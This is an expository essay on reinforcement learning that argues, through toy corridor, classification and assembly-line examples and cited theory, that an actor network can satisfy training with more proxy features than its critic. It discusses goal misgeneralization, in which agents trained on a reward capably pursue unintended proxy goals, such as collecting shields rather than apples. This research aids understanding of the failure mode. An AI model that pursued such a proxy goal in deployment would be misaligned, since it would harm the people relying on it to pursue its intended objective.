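# Action ranking and return prediction: why an actor may fit more proxies than its critic

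## Actors, critics and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. Many agents have two learned parts, usually neural networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions help train the actor.

An actor and its critic learn from the same experience, but the actor has to prefer the right action in each situation it meets, while the critic has to estimate future reward accurately. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the critic's task therefore takes more information than choosing the optimal action. They were concerned with agents that memorize details of their training levels, but a related argument applies to goals. If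 many features of an environment are good enough for choosing actions but few are good enough for predicting reward, an actor has more ways than a critic to succeed in training while tracking something its designers didn't intend.

### States, returns and values

At each step the agent is in a state and takes an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state; the actor is the network that computes it. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

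G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state s.

A toy problem in Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, makes these quantities concrete. Five cells stand in a column. The agent starts in one of the three inner cells and moves up or down, and the episode ends when it enters the cell at either end. Entering the bottom cell pays 1 and nothing else pays anything. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that flips a fair coin at every step, the arithmetic gives:

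| Inner cell | V | Q, up | Q, down | Advantage of down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.170 | 0 | 0.340 | +0.170 |
| Middle | 0.378 | 0.153 | 0.603 | +0.225 |
| Lower | 0.670 | 0.340 | 1.000 | +0.330 |

Moving down has a positive advantage in all three cells, so training pushes the policy towards always moving down. Once the policy does so, the state values become 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An actor that ignores its input and always outputs "down" is then optimal, but a critic must output three different values, so it can't be exactly right if it ignores its input.

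### The two training objectives

In their basic form the two objectives are:

- Actor, maximize: J(θ) = E[ Â(s, a) · log π_θ(a | s) ]
- Critic, minimize: L(φ) = E[ ( V_φ(s) − V̂ )² ]

Here θ and φ are the weights of the two networks, π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the actor gives to action a, and E is an average over experience collected with the current policy. Â is an estimate of the advantage, which the update treats as a fixed number. Gradient ascent on J makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, replaces the logarithm with the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to keep each round of updates from moving the policy too far.

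The critic's target V̂ can be computed in two ways. The first is to play the episode to its end and add up the discounted rewards, which gives an unbiased but noisy target. The second, bootstrapping, adds the reward from one step to the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state, r + γV(s′). This target is less noisy, but it is biased to the extent that the critic is still wrong. Murphy explains that practitioners often average targets computed over different numbers of steps.

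The critic also supplies the actor's learning signal, since r + γV(s′) − V(s) is an estimate of the advantage. A bad critic can therefore harm the actor during training. The argument about proxies concerns only what each network has to represent once it is trained.

A short derivation in Murphy shows that the expected policy gradient does not change if a quantity b(s), which depends on the state but not on the action, is subtracted from every action value in that state. The contribution of b(s) is b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. So if both action values in a cell of the column rose by 5, the actor's expected update there would stay the same, while the critic's target would rise by 5. Magnitudes still affect the actor's training, because actions with large advantages produce large updates, but the final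 policy can be optimal without encoding any of them.

### Underspecification, proxies and goal misgeneralization

Both objectives measure success on training experience, so neither determines what the networks will do elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a machine learning pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar expected loss on data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has a whole subspace of solutions. A pipeline that judges predictors only by their performance on the training distribution has no basis for preferring one of them, even if only one has learned the structure its designers wanted. D'Amour and colleagues found this problem in systems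 for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, performed similarly on held-out data but differently on tests that probed particular weaknesses.

Their definition covers supervised learning, where every input has a label. It applies to the critic almost unchanged, with squared error as the loss and the estimated return as the label, although the label shifts as the policy improves. The actor has no labels, and the natural substitute for low risk is high expected return on the training states. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) already uses the word in roughly this way, for environments in which training experience doesn't determine which feature earns the reward.

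The intended objective is what the designers want their reward to make the agent pursue. A proxy is a feature or goal that coincides with the intended objective in training but can differ from it elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns low reward because it appears to be optimizing something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must still have the capabilities the intended goal requires.

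In one example of goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gets a reward of +1 for an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys the monster that runs into it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake because it had experienced periods without monsters. In another environment, an agent got stuck near the top of the map after the experimenters flipped its view vertically, which Shah and colleagues treat as incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization.

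A critic does not pursue anything, so the term applies to it only in an extended sense. A critic follows a proxy when its predictions rise and fall with the proxy rather than with the available reward.

### The claim in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. An actor meets its objective on the training states if it prefers the right action in each of them. (Definition: a deterministic optimal policy needs only the top place in the ranking.)
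2. A critic meets its objective on the training states only if it outputs the right magnitude in each of them. (Definition: this is what zero error against the true state value means.)
3. Fewer of the available features, or sets of features, are sufficient for predicting those magnitudes than for preferring the right action. (Needs evidence.)
4. Training therefore constrains the actor's choice of proxy less than the critic's. (Needs evidence, even where step 3 holds.)

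Step 3 depends on the task and does not follow from the definitions alone. In the column of cells, it holds for γ = 0.9, where the actor needs no information about its position and the critic needs full information. It fails for γ = 1, because every inner cell then has a state value of 1 under a policy that always moves down, and a critic with a constant output is as good as an actor with a constant output. The asymmetry in this example comes from discounting, and in other tasks it will depend on other details of how rewards arrive.

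A critic that predicted Q for every action would also rank the actions. Most critics of the kind described here instead predict V, a single number for each state that doesn't distinguish between actions. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task in which features that predict the state value perfectly are not enough to identify the best action. The features that suffice for a critic are therefore not simply a subset of those that suffice for an actor. Some may help the critic but not the actor, so step 3 has to be a comparison of numbers.

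Step 4 also assumes that the actor's extra options include proxies, but they might all be different ways of detecting the intended objective. The critic can rely on proxies too, even though it needs more information. Suppose someone moves the reward to the top of the column after training. The actor that always moves down now fails, and so does the critic that learned to predict higher returns closer to the bottom. Position was enough for the critic to predict returns exactly during training, but it was still a proxy for the location of the reward.

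### Three readings

"More proxies fit the actor" can be a statement about functions, about features or about trained agents.

If the claim is about functions, it means that more actors than critics satisfy the training criterion. An actor network typically outputs a score for each action, and in the column any scores that rank "down" above "up" give the right preference. Critics that are exactly right must all output the same three numbers. The comparison gets harder when approximate success counts, as it always does in practice. A critic that outputs 0.9 in every cell has a mean squared error of about 0.006 under the always-down policy, if the agent visits the cells equally often, and a lenient threshold would accept it. Squared error and lost return have no common unit, so anyone who counts functions has to decide how much error in a critic is comparable to how much lost return in an actor,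 and that choice can change the count.

Interpreted in terms of features, the claim is that more features, or combinations of features, are sufficient for the actor than for the critic. This interpretation is closer to the original worry, since a proxy is a feature or a goal built on one, and it is the one Raileanu and Fergus's argument supports most directly. Researchers can also examine it by measuring what information the layers of a trained actor or critic contain, without counting functions.

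The strongest reading is that a trained actor is more likely to follow a proxy than a trained critic is. Someone deploying an agent would want to know this, but it doesn't follow from either of the weaker readings, because counting the features that suffice doesn't give a probability without an account of which ones training selects. Suppose ten features suffice for an actor and nine are proxies, while two suffice for a critic and one is a proxy. If training picked among sufficient features at random, the actor would learn a proxy nine times in ten and the critic half the time. But if the intended feature is the easiest of the actor's ten to learn, the actor may learn it almost every time, and if the proxy is the easier of the critic's two, the critic may learn the proxy almost every time.

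Researchers who study goal misgeneralization recognize that a proxy's fit to the training data does not explain why a network learns it. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's weights that both perform well in training but behave differently in the test. They attribute which one training produces to the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and to chance effects such as the random initial weights. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that are necessary but not jointly sufficient for goal misgeneralization: the training environment must be diverse enough to teach robust capabilities, and a proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training and separate from it later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough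 in training, at least one nearly optimal policy misgeneralizes. The proof shows only that such a policy is possible, and the paper states that it does not model inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues also found an actor and a critic following different proxies in CoinRun agents, but this observation does not explain why training settled on those proxies and not on others.

There are two counterpoints to any such explanation. Neural networks tend to rely on features that are easy to learn, even when many others would also work, so the number of sufficient features may matter much less than which one is easiest to learn. Actors and critics also often share most of their layers, so the critic's errors partly shape the features available to the actor.

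## What features an actor and a critic each need

A small example shows when predicting returns takes fewer features than preferring the right action. Two corridors run from left to right. One is 6 steps long with a blue background, and the other is 10 steps long with a red background. A coin worth 10 lies beside a wall at the right end of each corridor. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right, though moving left from the starting cell leaves it in place. An episode ends when the agent reaches the coin, and the discount factor is 0.9.

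Moving right is the best action everywhere, so an actor can be optimal without any input. The critic's task is harder because the state value depends on the distance to the coin. When the coin is d steps away and the agent always moves right, the reward arrives on the d-th step, so the value is 10 × 0.9^(d−1). At the start, this is 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 in the blue corridor and 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87 in the red one, and in both it rises to 10 in the last cell before the coin. If the two corridors come up equally often, a critic that ignores its input does best by always predicting the average, 7.00, which gives a root-mean-square error of 1.87.

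### Sufficient features

A feature can be treated as a function φ that gives each state a description, and it merges all the states that get the same description. Researchers call such a function a state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as a map from the environment's true states to abstract states, which may throw some information away. Whether a feature is sufficient depends on which states it merges:

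- φ is sufficient for the actor if, in every group of training states that it merges, at least one action is optimal in all of them.
- φ is sufficient for the critic, with tolerance ε, if the state values in every merged group lie within ε of a single number.

The tolerance matters because exact equality is rare outside toy problems, and a rule that merges only identical situations has nothing to merge when no two are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) studied approximate abstractions for this reason in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*.

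Some information is useless to both networks. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end, where the agent's sideways position affects neither the best action nor any of the values. In the two corridors, the features compare as follows:

| Feature | Sufficient for the actor? | Sufficient for the critic? |
|---|---|---|
| None ("go right") | Yes | No: values from 3.87 to 10 share one output |
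| Background colour | Yes | No: values from 5.90 to 10 share the output for blue |
| Steps taken | Yes | No: 5.90 and 3.87 share the output for the first step |
| Distance to the coin | Yes | Yes |
| Distance to the wall | Yes | Yes |
| Colour and steps taken | Yes | Yes |

Colour and steps taken work together because the colour determines the length of the corridor and, since the agent always moves right, the number of steps determines its position.

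Counting groupings gives an idea of how much tighter the critic's condition is. The corridors have 16 cells in which the agent chooses an action, and there are 10,480,142,147 ways to divide them into groups. All of these suffice for the actor, since every cell has the same best action, but only 64 suffice for the critic, even with a tolerance of 0.05. The only cells a critic can merge are a blue cell and the red cell at the same distance from the coin, and there are six such pairs, which gives 2^6 groupings. Nearly all of the groupings that suffice for the actor are arbitrary, and no network is likely to learn them, so the ratio measures only how little the actor's objective rules out.

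The critic's objective rules out "go right", the crudest proxy available to the actor, but it can't distinguish the coin from the wall because the two are always side by side. Adding more corridors of the same design wouldn't help.

A critic that uses colour and steps taken has memorised its training levels. It stores a length for each corridor colour and subtracts the number of steps taken. It would have no stored length for a new green corridor 8 steps long, while a critic that measured the distance to the coin would still be right. Memorising a thousand corridors with different backgrounds would also require a thousand stored lengths, whereas distance would remain a single feature. In this task only the critic gains anything by memorising, because the actor would not choose better if it knew which corridor it was in.

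### Inequalities and equations

The same comparison has a geometric form when both networks are linear. Each receives a vector x(s) of n feature values and computes a weighted sum. The actor has weights w, and it moves right if w · x(s) is positive and left if it is negative. The critic has weights u and predicts u · x(s). Success on the training states then means:

- Actor: y(s) · (w · x(s)) > 0 for every s, where y(s) is +1 if right is the best action and −1 if left is.
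- Critic: u · x(s) = V(s) for every s.

Each of the actor's inequalities admits the half of the weight space on one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that satisfy all of them form an open cone, so a solution remains a solution when it is multiplied by any positive number or changed slightly in any direction. The exact solutions to the critic's stricter equations, if there are any, form an affine subspace, which is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. This subspace has n − r dimensions, where r is the number of linearly independent feature vectors among the training states. Moving off it, even slightly, makes at least one prediction wrong.

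In the corridors, three features are enough to see the difference: a constant 1, the closeness of the coin, g = 0.9^(distance to coin − 1), and the closeness of the wall, h, which has the same formula with the distance to the wall. In training g and h are always equal and range from 0.387 to 1. The conditions become:

- Actor: w₀ + (w₁ + w₂)g > 0 for every g that occurs.
- Critic: u₀ = 0 and u₁ + u₂ = 10.

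The actor's solutions include (1, 0, 0), which uses only the constant and always goes right, (0, 1, 0), which uses only the coin, and (0, 0, 1), which uses only the wall. They also include (1, −0.5, 0), an actor whose preference for moving right weakens as the coin gets closer but never disappears. The critic's solutions form a line through (0, 10, 0), which uses only the coin, and (0, 0, 10), which uses only the wall. The line includes every mixture of the two, such as (0, 5, 5), but no critic that uses only the constant.

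Every critic on this line predicts returns perfectly in training, but their predictions differ if someone puts the coin four steps short of the wall. One step before the coin, the true value is 10. The coin critic predicts 10, the wall critic 6.56, and the even mixture 8.28.

Adding that corridor to the training set makes g and h differ in some states, so u₂ must be zero and (0, 10, 0) is the only solution left for the critic. The actor can still use the constant or the wall, because the coin is still to its right. To exclude "go right", the designers would need a level with the coin to the agent's left. More varied training can therefore remove a proxy from the critic's options while leaving it available to the actor.

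The geometric argument has two limits. First, a critic with many features still has plenty of room for proxies. With 1,000 features and 16 training states whose feature vectors are linearly independent, its exact solutions fill 984 dimensions. Second, the actor's solutions take up more volume than the critic's in every linear task that both networks can solve, even when the critic needs less information than the actor. The actor's solutions form an open cone, which has the full dimension of the weight space whenever it isn't empty, while the critic's exact solutions have a lower dimension whenever any state has a nonzero feature.

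### Discounting, success rates and action gaps

As in the column of cells, the critic needs the distance only because of discounting. At a discount factor of 0.999, the two starting values are 9.95 and 9.91, and a critic that always predicts 9.955 is off by at most 0.045. With a tolerance of 0.05, all ten billion groupings suffice for the critic, as they do for the actor.

Whether an error is small enough to ignore depends partly on the implementation. Some training programs rescale the critic's targets to a fixed variance. In these corridors the values vary only with distance, so rescaling would magnify the difference between 9.95 and 9.91, and the critic would need the distance again. In a task with noisy returns, the noise would add to the variance, so the difference could stay small after rescaling.

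Failure can also make the critic's task harder. Suppose obstacles lie along the corridors and the agent, partway through training, fails at each step with probability q, which ends the episode without a reward. The value at distance d is then 10 × γ^(d−1) × (1 − q)^d, so the chance of failure acts as a second discount:

| Discount factor | Chance of failure per step | Starting value, 6 steps | Starting value, 10 steps |
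|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 5.90 | 3.87 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 9.51 | 9.14 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 9.95 | 9.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 9.37 | 8.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 5.29 | 3.46 |

With a 10% chance of failure per step, the agent reaches the coin in 53% of attempts at the short corridor and 35% at the long one. The critic then needs distance about as much as it did at a discount factor of 0.9. The actor has to detect the obstacles, but it still doesn't have to detect the coin. The critic needs distance less as the agent learns to clear the obstacles. A critic may therefore learn features early in training that it no longer needs once the agent is trained, and the sufficiency conditions don't determine whether it keeps them.

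Rewards of different sizes have a similar effect at any discount factor. If the coin in the red corridor were worth 20, only the critic would have to distinguish the coins. In Anderson's 13-state problem, too, the policy is simple to represent but the value function is not.

Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) write in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* that one reason to learn a policy directly is that good policies are sometimes simpler to represent and learn than good value functions. Another is the action gap, the difference in action value between the best action and the next best. When the gap is large, even a rough estimate of the action values ranks the best action first. Their analysis assumes that, for a state drawn at random, the probability of a nonzero gap no larger than ε is at most c·ε^ζ, where c and ζ are constants of the problem. If ζ is large, near-ties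 are rare, and the estimated action values can be quite inaccurate in much of the state space without changing which action ranks first.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the smallest gap between action values in the corridors is at the start of the red one, where moving right is worth 3.87 and moving left, which wastes a step, is worth 3.49. Action-value estimates with errors below 0.19 will therefore rank the actions correctly in every cell. At 0.999, the gaps shrink to between 0.01 and 0.02, and estimates with errors of up to 0.05 could rank the actions wrongly in every cell. A discount factor close to 1 thus makes state values easier to predict but actions harder to choose by comparing their predicted values.

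Farahmand and colleagues also point out that a mistake loses less return when the gap between action values is small, so their algorithm weights each wrong choice by the estimated gap. At a discount factor of 0.999, one wasted move to the left reduces the return by about 0.02. A policy can therefore make an occasional mistake with little loss, but it still has to move right often enough to reach the coin, since an agent that always moves left loses the whole return.

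### Classification reverses the comparison

In an image classification task, the critic can need less information than the actor. The agent sees one image and chooses a label, then gets a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends. An optimal policy earns 1 on every image, so V = 1 everywhere and a critic that always outputs 1 is exactly right. The actor has to distinguish all the classes. With five pictures of cats and five of dogs, there are 115,975 ways to group the ten pictures. Any of these groupings gives the critic enough information, but the actor needs one of the 2,704 that never put a cat and a dog in the same group.

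In a linear version of the task, the actor's open cone of weights still has more volume than the critic's affine subspace, so comparing volumes does not reveal this reversal.

The actor can still follow a proxy. If every dog in the training set stands on grass, grass is a sufficient feature for recognising dogs. The critic does not need to represent the dog or the grass, so its accuracy in training is no evidence that it tracks anything the designers care about. If later images are so blurred that the actor is right only half the time, a critic that learned to output 1 will keep predicting 1.

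The critic needs more information while the actor is still learning, because V(s) is then the probability that the current actor labels image s correctly. An untrained actor that guesses evenly between cat and dog has a value of 0.5 on every image, so the critic can output a constant. Once the actor is right on some images and wrong on others, the critic must distinguish between them. When the actor has learned them all, a constant is enough again. The critic therefore needs more information when the actor's success rate varies more across images, and a uniformly low success rate does not create this need.

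By contrast, a critic that predicts Q needs features that identify the image's class throughout training, just as a successful actor does, because the right label has an action value of 1 and the wrong one has an action value of 0.

### The hierarchy of state abstractions

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put several such requirements in order. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The same three researchers summarise the scheme in a companion paper (Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*). It has five kinds of abstraction, which differ in what the merged states must have in common. From finest to coarsest they are:

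1. Model: the same reward for each action, and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group.
2. Q^π: the same action values under every policy.
3. Q*: the same action values under an optimal policy.
4. a*: the same optimal action, with the same value.
5. π*: the same optimal action.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the two ends of this hierarchy similarly. The finest is bisimulation, another name for the model-preserving kind, and the coarsest is a partition by optimal action, which matches the actor's sufficiency condition.

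Features that are sufficient for Q are also sufficient for the optimal policy. If two states have the same optimal action values, the same action is best in both. Their state values also match, since V under an optimal policy is the largest action value. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) relies on this level of the hierarchy in robotics. Its abstraction preserves the optimal action values, so by a theorem from Li and colleagues, Q-learning, which learns action values directly, is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy.

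Preserving V alone is not one of the five kinds and does not fit into their ordering. Two images with different labels have the same state value but different best actions, while two cells of a corridor can have the same best action but different state values, so neither kind of match implies the other. Features shared by an optimal actor and its critic must therefore distinguish states that differ in value or best action, as the a* abstraction does.

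Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a grid world whose state consists of an X position, a Y position, a colour and a counter. Two of the four actions raise the colour or the counter by one. The penalty for raising the counter is always 1, but the penalty for raising the colour grows with the colour's current value. The optimal action depends only on X. The optimal action together with its value depends on X and Y. The full set of optimal action values depends on X, Y and the colour, because a Q function includes the penalty for raising the colour even though an optimal agent never raises it. None of the three depends on the counter.

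The actor needs the least information in this case, but Walsh and colleagues also show that this can be too little to learn from. A planner that sees only X produces a policy that is suboptimal in the full grid world. More generally, merging states that share an optimal action but differ in value blends their rewards and transitions, which can make a different action look best. Q-learning with such features can also settle on action values that rank the wrong action first. Walsh and colleagues add that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still work. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* makes the related point that an algorithm's features must be able to express a good policy for the algorithm to learn it, but that this doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will learn it.

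An actor trained with a critic is between these cases, because its updates depend on the critic's advantage estimates. In the corridors, a critic without input predicts the same value c everywhere, so the one-step estimate r + γV(s′) − V(s) is −0.1c for both actions in every cell except the last. The actor would get no information about which way to go until it stood next to the coin. "Go right" is sufficient for the trained actor, but an agent with this critic would learn it slowly.

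*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) shows that preserving the model, the top of the hierarchy, doesn't always preserve the action values of a policy that depends on irrelevant features. This exception matters for critics trained on the current policy. The counterexample uses two states that differ only in something irrelevant to the task, such as the background. Taking the same action in each leads to two new states that are also equivalent for the task. If the policy reacts to the background, it may choose different actions in the new states and earn different returns. In that case, the original states have different action values.

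If the actor hesitates in corridors with red backgrounds but not blue ones, the expected return three steps from the coin is lower in the red corridor. The critic then has to represent colour as well as distance to the coin. An actor's reliance on an irrelevant feature can therefore add to what its critic must represent, but only if that reliance changes the training returns. An actor that moves right everywhere because of the wall has the same state values as one that moves right because of the coin, so no critic could distinguish them from the training returns.

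### The assembly line

In the column of cells and the two corridors, the policy is so simple that any feature is enough for the actor. In the assembly-line task from Garcin and colleagues, the actor and the critic need different information. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It can see the specifications for the current level, the parts on the line and which of them it has to inspect. A correct decision earns a higher reward than a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or has inspected every part. Levels differ in their specifications and in the number and order of their parts.

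Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as the smallest set of internal states that allows a network to reach its lowest possible loss. The actor's optimal representation has two internal states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The critic's has one for each possible state value, which under an optimal policy depends on how many parts remain. If each correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting, the value is 5 when five parts remain, whether the next part is sound or defective.

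The critic's representation therefore contains nothing that helps the agent judge the current part. According to Garcin and colleagues, an actor that sees only this representation can do no better than reject every part, which at least keeps the episode from ending early.

The actor still has more sufficient groupings than the critic here. There are ten possible situations, with up to five parts remaining and the next part either sound or defective. The actor only has to distinguish sound parts from defective ones, which 2,704 groupings do. Only 32 groupings are sufficient for the critic, because it must separate situations with different numbers of parts left. Step 3 therefore holds by this count, although the critic's minimal feature, the number of parts left, is useless to the actor.

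Both networks can memorise training levels in this task. Garcin and colleagues describe an actor that has learned to identify level 1 by the three objects on the line and to reject the triangle there. Such a rule can be optimal on the training levels but fail on new ones. A further reason for the critic to encode information about levels is that the state value itself helps identify the level. A value of 5 rules out every level with fewer than five parts, just as a value below 5.90 occurs only in the red corridor. Garcin and colleagues therefore expect a critic's representation to generally contain more information about the level than an actor's, and they tested this by measuring trained networks.

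In the assembly line, a trunk shared by the actor and the critic must distinguish all ten situations, because no coarser grouping suffices for both. A trunk with enough capacity can do this, but Garcin and colleagues argue that one with limited capacity may fail to extract the information that the optimal policy requires.

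## Theorems and small models comparing policies with value functions

A network with little capacity can sometimes represent a good policy but not the action values. In *Approximating a Policy Can be Easier Than Approximating a Value Function*, Anderson (2000) designed a small problem with this property and trained two learners on it. One predicted action values and chose actions by comparing them, while the other adjusted its action probabilities directly.

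### Anderson's 13 states

Thirteen states form a row. The agent starts in state 1, and a trial ends when it reaches state 13 or after 100 steps. In states 1 to 4, action A moves the agent forward one state and action B moves it back one. From state 5 onwards, the two actions swap roles. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that entering state 8, 9 or 10 gives −7, −6 or −5. Rewards are not discounted. The optimal policy takes A in the first four states and B in the rest. Anderson gives its return as −28, but the rules he prints add up to −27. The two figures differ because his diagram has one more position than his program.

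The printed rules give these action values under the optimal policy:

| State | Best action | Its value | Value of the other action | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | −24 | −26 | 2 |
| 5 | B | −23 | −25 | 2 |
| 7 | B | −21 | −23 | 2 |
| 8 | B | −14 | −22 | 8 |
| 9 | B | −8 | −21 | 13 |
| 10 | B | −3 | −14 | 11 |

Both learners used a neural network with one input, the state's number, and one hidden unit. The hidden unit's output is an S-shaped curve over the row of states, and training adjusts the curve's position and steepness. One curve is enough to represent the optimal policy, which only has to switch from A to B between states 4 and 5.

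The Q-learning network predicted action values with one output for each action, and each output was a scaled and shifted copy of the same curve. That curve had to place the switch between states 4 and 5, where the action gap is only 2, and also reproduce the climb from −21 to −3 between states 7 and 10. Anderson argues informally that doing both takes at least one more hidden unit.

He chose each algorithm's settings for its best performance and ran 100,000 trials. Q-learning began with returns between −120 and −180 and came close to −28 by trial 33,000. At that point the network ranked the actions correctly but fitted the steep climb badly. By trial 43,150 it fitted the climb well, but the curve had shifted, and the network now ranked the wrong action first in states 5 and 6. The agent could no longer get past state 5, so it received a reward of −1 for each of its 100 steps. Training kept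 alternating between these two states of the network, with brief spells of returns near −100 between periods of near-optimal performance. The agent probably recovered each time because, while stuck, it stopped visiting states 8 to 10, so its updates no longer fitted the curve to them.

The policy-only learner, an algorithm by Baxter and Bartlett, got close to −28 fairly quickly and stayed there. Its final action probabilities were near 0 or 1 in every state.

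With a second hidden unit, Anderson's Q-learning agent also came close to −28. Its one remaining flaw was in state 4, where it chose A with probability 0.6 instead of 1. More training didn't help, though Anderson expected more hidden units would. The two units had learned curves very similar to the two configurations the single unit had oscillated between.

Anderson warned that his results "do not support any general conclusions" about which kind of algorithm is better. He also called it much too simple to judge algorithms only by which function is easier to represent, since a learned value function can speed up learning by providing a baseline for rewards. But he suggested that an optimal value function is probably at least as complex as the optimal policy, because it has to represent both the boundaries between regions with different best actions and the variation in value within each region.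 This reasoning applies to the action values he used but not to V, which is constant in the image classification task.

The experiment can't show which proxies a learner would choose, because the state's number was the only input and neither learner had competing features to choose from. The instability also doesn't carry over directly to an actor with its own network, because that actor's action preferences don't come from comparing the critic's outputs. The experiment more closely matches an actor and a critic that share a small trunk, where the same units have to serve both.

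### Wrong values and right actions

Anderson's network had too few units for its task, but accurate values and correct ranking can conflict even in a model with a single weight. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives an example with two states, where the estimated value of each state is a weight w times a fixed feature of that state. Any negative w ranks state 2 above state 1, which produces the optimal policy. Yet a standard method for learning values, trained on experience from the optimal policy, converges to a w that ranks state 1 higher.

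For example, suppose two states have features 2 and 1 and true values 8 and 10. With equal weight on both states, the least-squares solution is w = 5.2, which gives estimates of 10.4 and 5.2, in the wrong order. Setting w to −1 gives −2 and −1, which are much less accurate but in the right order. Minimizing prediction error therefore ranks the states incorrectly, even though the same features allow a correct ranking.

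Value functions with similar errors can also produce policies of different quality. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) compares approximate methods on a network of one server and up to six client computers. Two of the methods produced value functions with a relative error of 12%, but one method's policy was worth as much as the optimal policy, while the other's was worth 9% less.

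The action-gap condition from Farahmand and colleagues, P(0 < gap ≤ ε) ≤ c·ε^ζ, limits how much an agent loses by choosing actions from inaccurate values. With two actions, a bound on the loss from a single choice follows in four steps:

1. Suppose every estimated action value is within ε of the true one.
2. The estimates can then put the wrong action first only where the gap is at most 2ε.
3. States with a nonzero gap that small have a probability of at most c·(2ε)^ζ.
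4. A wrong choice in one of them costs at most 2ε.

The expected loss from one choice is therefore at most c·(2ε)^(1+ζ). If c = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 for ζ = 0, 0.01 for ζ = 1 and 0.001 for ζ = 2. Every task with two actions satisfies the condition with ζ = 0 and c = 1, but the bound is then 2ε, the same as in the worst case.

Farahmand and colleagues study a family of algorithms that repeatedly estimate action values and then fit a policy to the actions with the highest estimates. They prove that when the action gaps are favourable, the algorithm converges at a faster rate than its action-value estimates. Without any assumption about the gaps, the two rates are the same.

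In state 9 of Anderson's problem, value estimates can be wrong and still pick the right action. The true values are −8 for B and −21 for A, so estimates of −14 and −15 would each be wrong by 6 but still put B first. In state 5, the true values are −23 and −25, so errors only slightly larger than 1 could reverse the order. The network that lost the policy lost it in states 5 and 6, where the gaps between the actions' values are small.

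The same failure shows why a bound on the loss from one choice does not bound the loss in the whole return. A single wrong step from state 5 lowers the return by 2, but Anderson's agent repeated it every time it came back to that state, and its return fell from about −28 to about −100. With discounting, repetition can multiply the loss from one choice by up to 1/(1 − γ). Another factor applies if the policy visits states with small gaps more often than they appear in random draws.

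A feature that only roughly tracks the return can be a good enough proxy for an actor, while a critic trained to predict action values from it would still be penalized for the remaining error.

### Russo's bounds when features merge states

Policy learners have an advantage in small problems partly because of their training objective, even when policy and value learners can represent the same policies. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) separates the effect of the objective from that of representation by studying agents whose policy and value estimates use the same fixed grouping of states.

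Russo compares two methods. Approximate policy iteration fits action values to the current policy by least squares, switches to the action with the highest estimate in each group, and repeats. Policy gradient makes small changes to the action probabilities that raise the expected return. The error that the grouping introduces, ε, is the largest difference between the values of the same action in two states of the same group, under any policy that treats each group alike. Regret is the loss compared with an optimal policy, multiplied by 1 − γ to turn it into a loss per step. The bounds are:

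- Policy gradient: regret is at most 2ε once no small change that respects the groups would improve the policy. (The paper's abstract omits the factor of 2.)
- Approximate policy iteration: in at least one problem, regret stays at or above γε / (4(1 − γ)), however long the method runs.

With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, policy gradient loses at most 2 per step, while approximate policy iteration can lose at least 24.75. At γ = 0.999, approximate policy iteration can lose at least 249.75, while the limit for policy gradient stays at 2. The guarantee for policy gradient requires that episodes sometimes start in every group, and it does not account for errors from limited data or from stopping too early.

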